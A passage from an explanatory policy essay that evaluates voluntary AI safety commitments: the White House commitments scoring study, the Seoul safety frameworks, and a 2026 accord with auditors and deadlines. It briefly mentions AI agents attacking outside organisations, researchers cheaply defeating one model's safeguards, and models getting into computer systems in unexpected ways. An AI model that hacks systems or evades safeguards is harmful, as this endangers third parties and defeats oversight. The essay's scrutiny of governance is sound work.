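| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Have testers attack models before release | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on major social problems and educate the public | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

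The study gives two averages for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir, an American data company, inconsistently. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which gives the 17% average in their summary. Their detailed tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. The difference is three points out of 480, so it barely affects the overall average, and protection of weights has the lowest average either way.

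### What a zero can hide

Company A in the example would score zero for its programme against insider theft, the same as a company with no programme. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Only one of the eight commitments asked companies to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The 17% figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot check whether companies protect their weights, but weak evidence that companies leave them unprotected.

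The same problem affects the overall average. The 16 companies received 224 zeros. If they had done half of the things scored zero without making it public, their true average would be about 77%.

The scores for rewarding outside researchers are stronger evidence of inaction, because a company gains little from offering a reward that nobody knows about. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, though some zeros reflect unclear documents. Salesforce, for example, paid people who found security flaws but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

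Other features of the study raise the scores. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet they received full points for marking such content. Without those 32 automatic points, the average would be about 50%. Every company also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, although membership required little effort after joining.

The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores, though they would have agreed on about half if they had awarded points at random at the study's overall rate. They disagreed mainly because the commitments were vague. One required companies to work on "protecting children" without defining what would be enough. Meta got the point for working with child protection charities, but a stricter scorer could reasonably have withheld it because encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the company from detecting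 some abuse.

A high score for disclosure does not guarantee strong safeguards either. Google ranked third in the study, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models whose safeguards FAR.AI defeated cheaply. The White House had asked companies to test their models and report the results, not to reach a particular level of protection.

The study also cannot establish that companies acted because the White House asked them to. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. Researchers could test this by applying the same 30 questions to documents published before July 2023. If a company scored 70% on those documents and 75% in 2024, the White House's request would explain little of its later score.

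### The Seoul commitments

The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check, because they required each company to publish a document by a deadline. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the total later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

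METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies. The other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published none, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). By this simple measure, 60% of the signatories complied.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, checked the 16 original signatories against every part of the promise and found that most had fallen short, including Meta and xAI. METR's list includes both companies, although xAI had published only a draft. The results differ because METR listed companies that had a framework, while the Midas Project checked whether each framework contained everything the company had promised.

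*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the 12 documents commit companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It concluded that vague wording often makes it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it has kept its commitments.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" cyber level in its own framework. Whether the release was consistent with the most important Seoul promise depends on whether OpenAI's safeguards reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

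The Seoul commitment provides better evidence than the White House study on whether commitments cause companies to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so Seoul cannot have prompted theirs. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the first half of February 2025, around the deadline. Six companies in three countries would be unlikely to publish such documents within two weeks of each other without the commitment. The commitment probably caused some companies to write frameworks, or at least to write them sooner. It is much less clear that the frameworks changed how those companies build models.

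Nobody seems to have repeated the White House or Seoul scorings with evidence from 2026. A newer assessment, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), scores the governments of 24 countries instead, and finds most of them weaker at verifying compliance than at setting up institutions. The China-based conference recommends that countries coordinate their checks so that they can compare companies' promises with what the companies do over time.

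### The accord of September 2026

Trump signed an accord with six companies on 29 September 2026, after reports of AI agents attacking outside organisations. The companies' signatories were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI, now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

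Part of the industry had also asked for the accord, which Trump presented as his request to the industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Stan cites reports that Zuckerberg then drafted it, and a company that helps write a request can make it easy to fulfil.

Under the accord, each company is to introduce internal safety controls, monitor its models, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of its board review the findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some companies were already doing some of this, and that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. If the halt had come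 a week later, observers might have attributed it to the accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they cannot see inside each other's laboratories, and a company that accuses a competitor invites the same scrutiny of itself.

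The accord originally had no deadlines, and in early November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported. By then Trump had created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

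On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, which should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

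These dates make part of the accord checkable, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the promises remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a very low one. The administration does not seem to have promised that the auditors' findings will be public.

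### Reputation, the threat of law and delay

Supporters of voluntary requests argue that companies keep their promises because they want to protect their reputations and avoid stricter laws. Requests are also quick. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed accord in about a week, whereas a statute can take years and may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment before a government fixes one of them in law.

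Critics reply that promises let companies and politicians appear to have dealt with a problem, which reduces the pressure for a law. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents.

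The two sides partly describe the same mechanism. Suppose a new law would cost a company $300 million and keeping a promise would cost it $20 million. If keeping the promise lowers the chance of the law by ten percentage points, it saves the company an expected $30 million, so the company keeps its promise. The threat of law works here because the company expects its good conduct to help prevent or delay the law. This may serve the public well if the promise achieves most of what the law would have done, but not if it achieves little.

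If legislators instead judge the industry as a whole, one company's conduct might lower the chance of a law by only two percentage points, which is worth $6 million to the company. It would then do best to sign the promise, spend little on it and hope that its competitors behave well enough to satisfy legislators.

The American chemical industry gives some reason to doubt that voluntary commitments without penalties change how companies behave. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, its trade association adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no real penalties for members that ignored it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using pollution figures that the law required factories to report. Members did not improve faster than the others, and may have improved more slowly. Researchers who study AI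 companies' conduct have no comparable figures.

Reputation seems to have had some effect on AI companies where outsiders could see a failure. Most of the Seoul signatories published their document by the public deadline, but eight did not, and none of the eight seems to have suffered much for it. We cannot tell from the White House scores whether reputation fails to influence conduct that outsiders cannot see, such as protecting model weights, because Wang and colleagues could not distinguish companies that complied without disclosing it from those that did not comply.

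The threat of legal requirements was probably more credible in 2023 than in September 2026. The Biden administration described its commitments as a step towards binding rules, and three months later it issued an executive order that made some reporting mandatory. The 2026 accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But on the day he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Companies that believed him had more reason to expect legal constraints from Congress, the states and the courts than from the White House.

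The evidence on whether voluntary commitments delay legislation is mixed. Congress does not seem to have turned the 2023 commitments into law in more than three years, which is what critics would predict. But it has also failed for much longer to pass a general privacy law, so it might not have legislated on AI even without the commitments. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, has not passed the binding rules its government promised in 2024 either.

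Elsewhere, voluntary frameworks helped prepare for legislation. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, less than two years after the Seoul summit, and the EU's code asks for similar documents. Legislators could ask for these documents more easily because leading companies had already shown they could write them. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises as an important step but said regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

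If a law requires a company to follow its own voluntary framework, and the framework commits the company only to "appropriate" safeguards, a regulator will struggle to prove a breach. Stelling and colleagues' finding about vague wording therefore matters more now that legislators rely on voluntary documents.

Even without a new law, a precise promise can have legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it would have a much clearer case against a company that falsely announced it had hired an independent safety auditor than against one that had only promised to be responsible. The FTC would still have to decide to bring the case, and its chairman helps lead the task force that negotiated the deadlines.

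Wang and colleagues recommend that governments specify what evidence would satisfy each commitment and have companies report on their progress, for example after six months. If the September accord followed this timetable, each company would publish a report by the end of March 2027. The report could name the auditor, list the models and records the auditor examined, and describe what the company had changed since signing.
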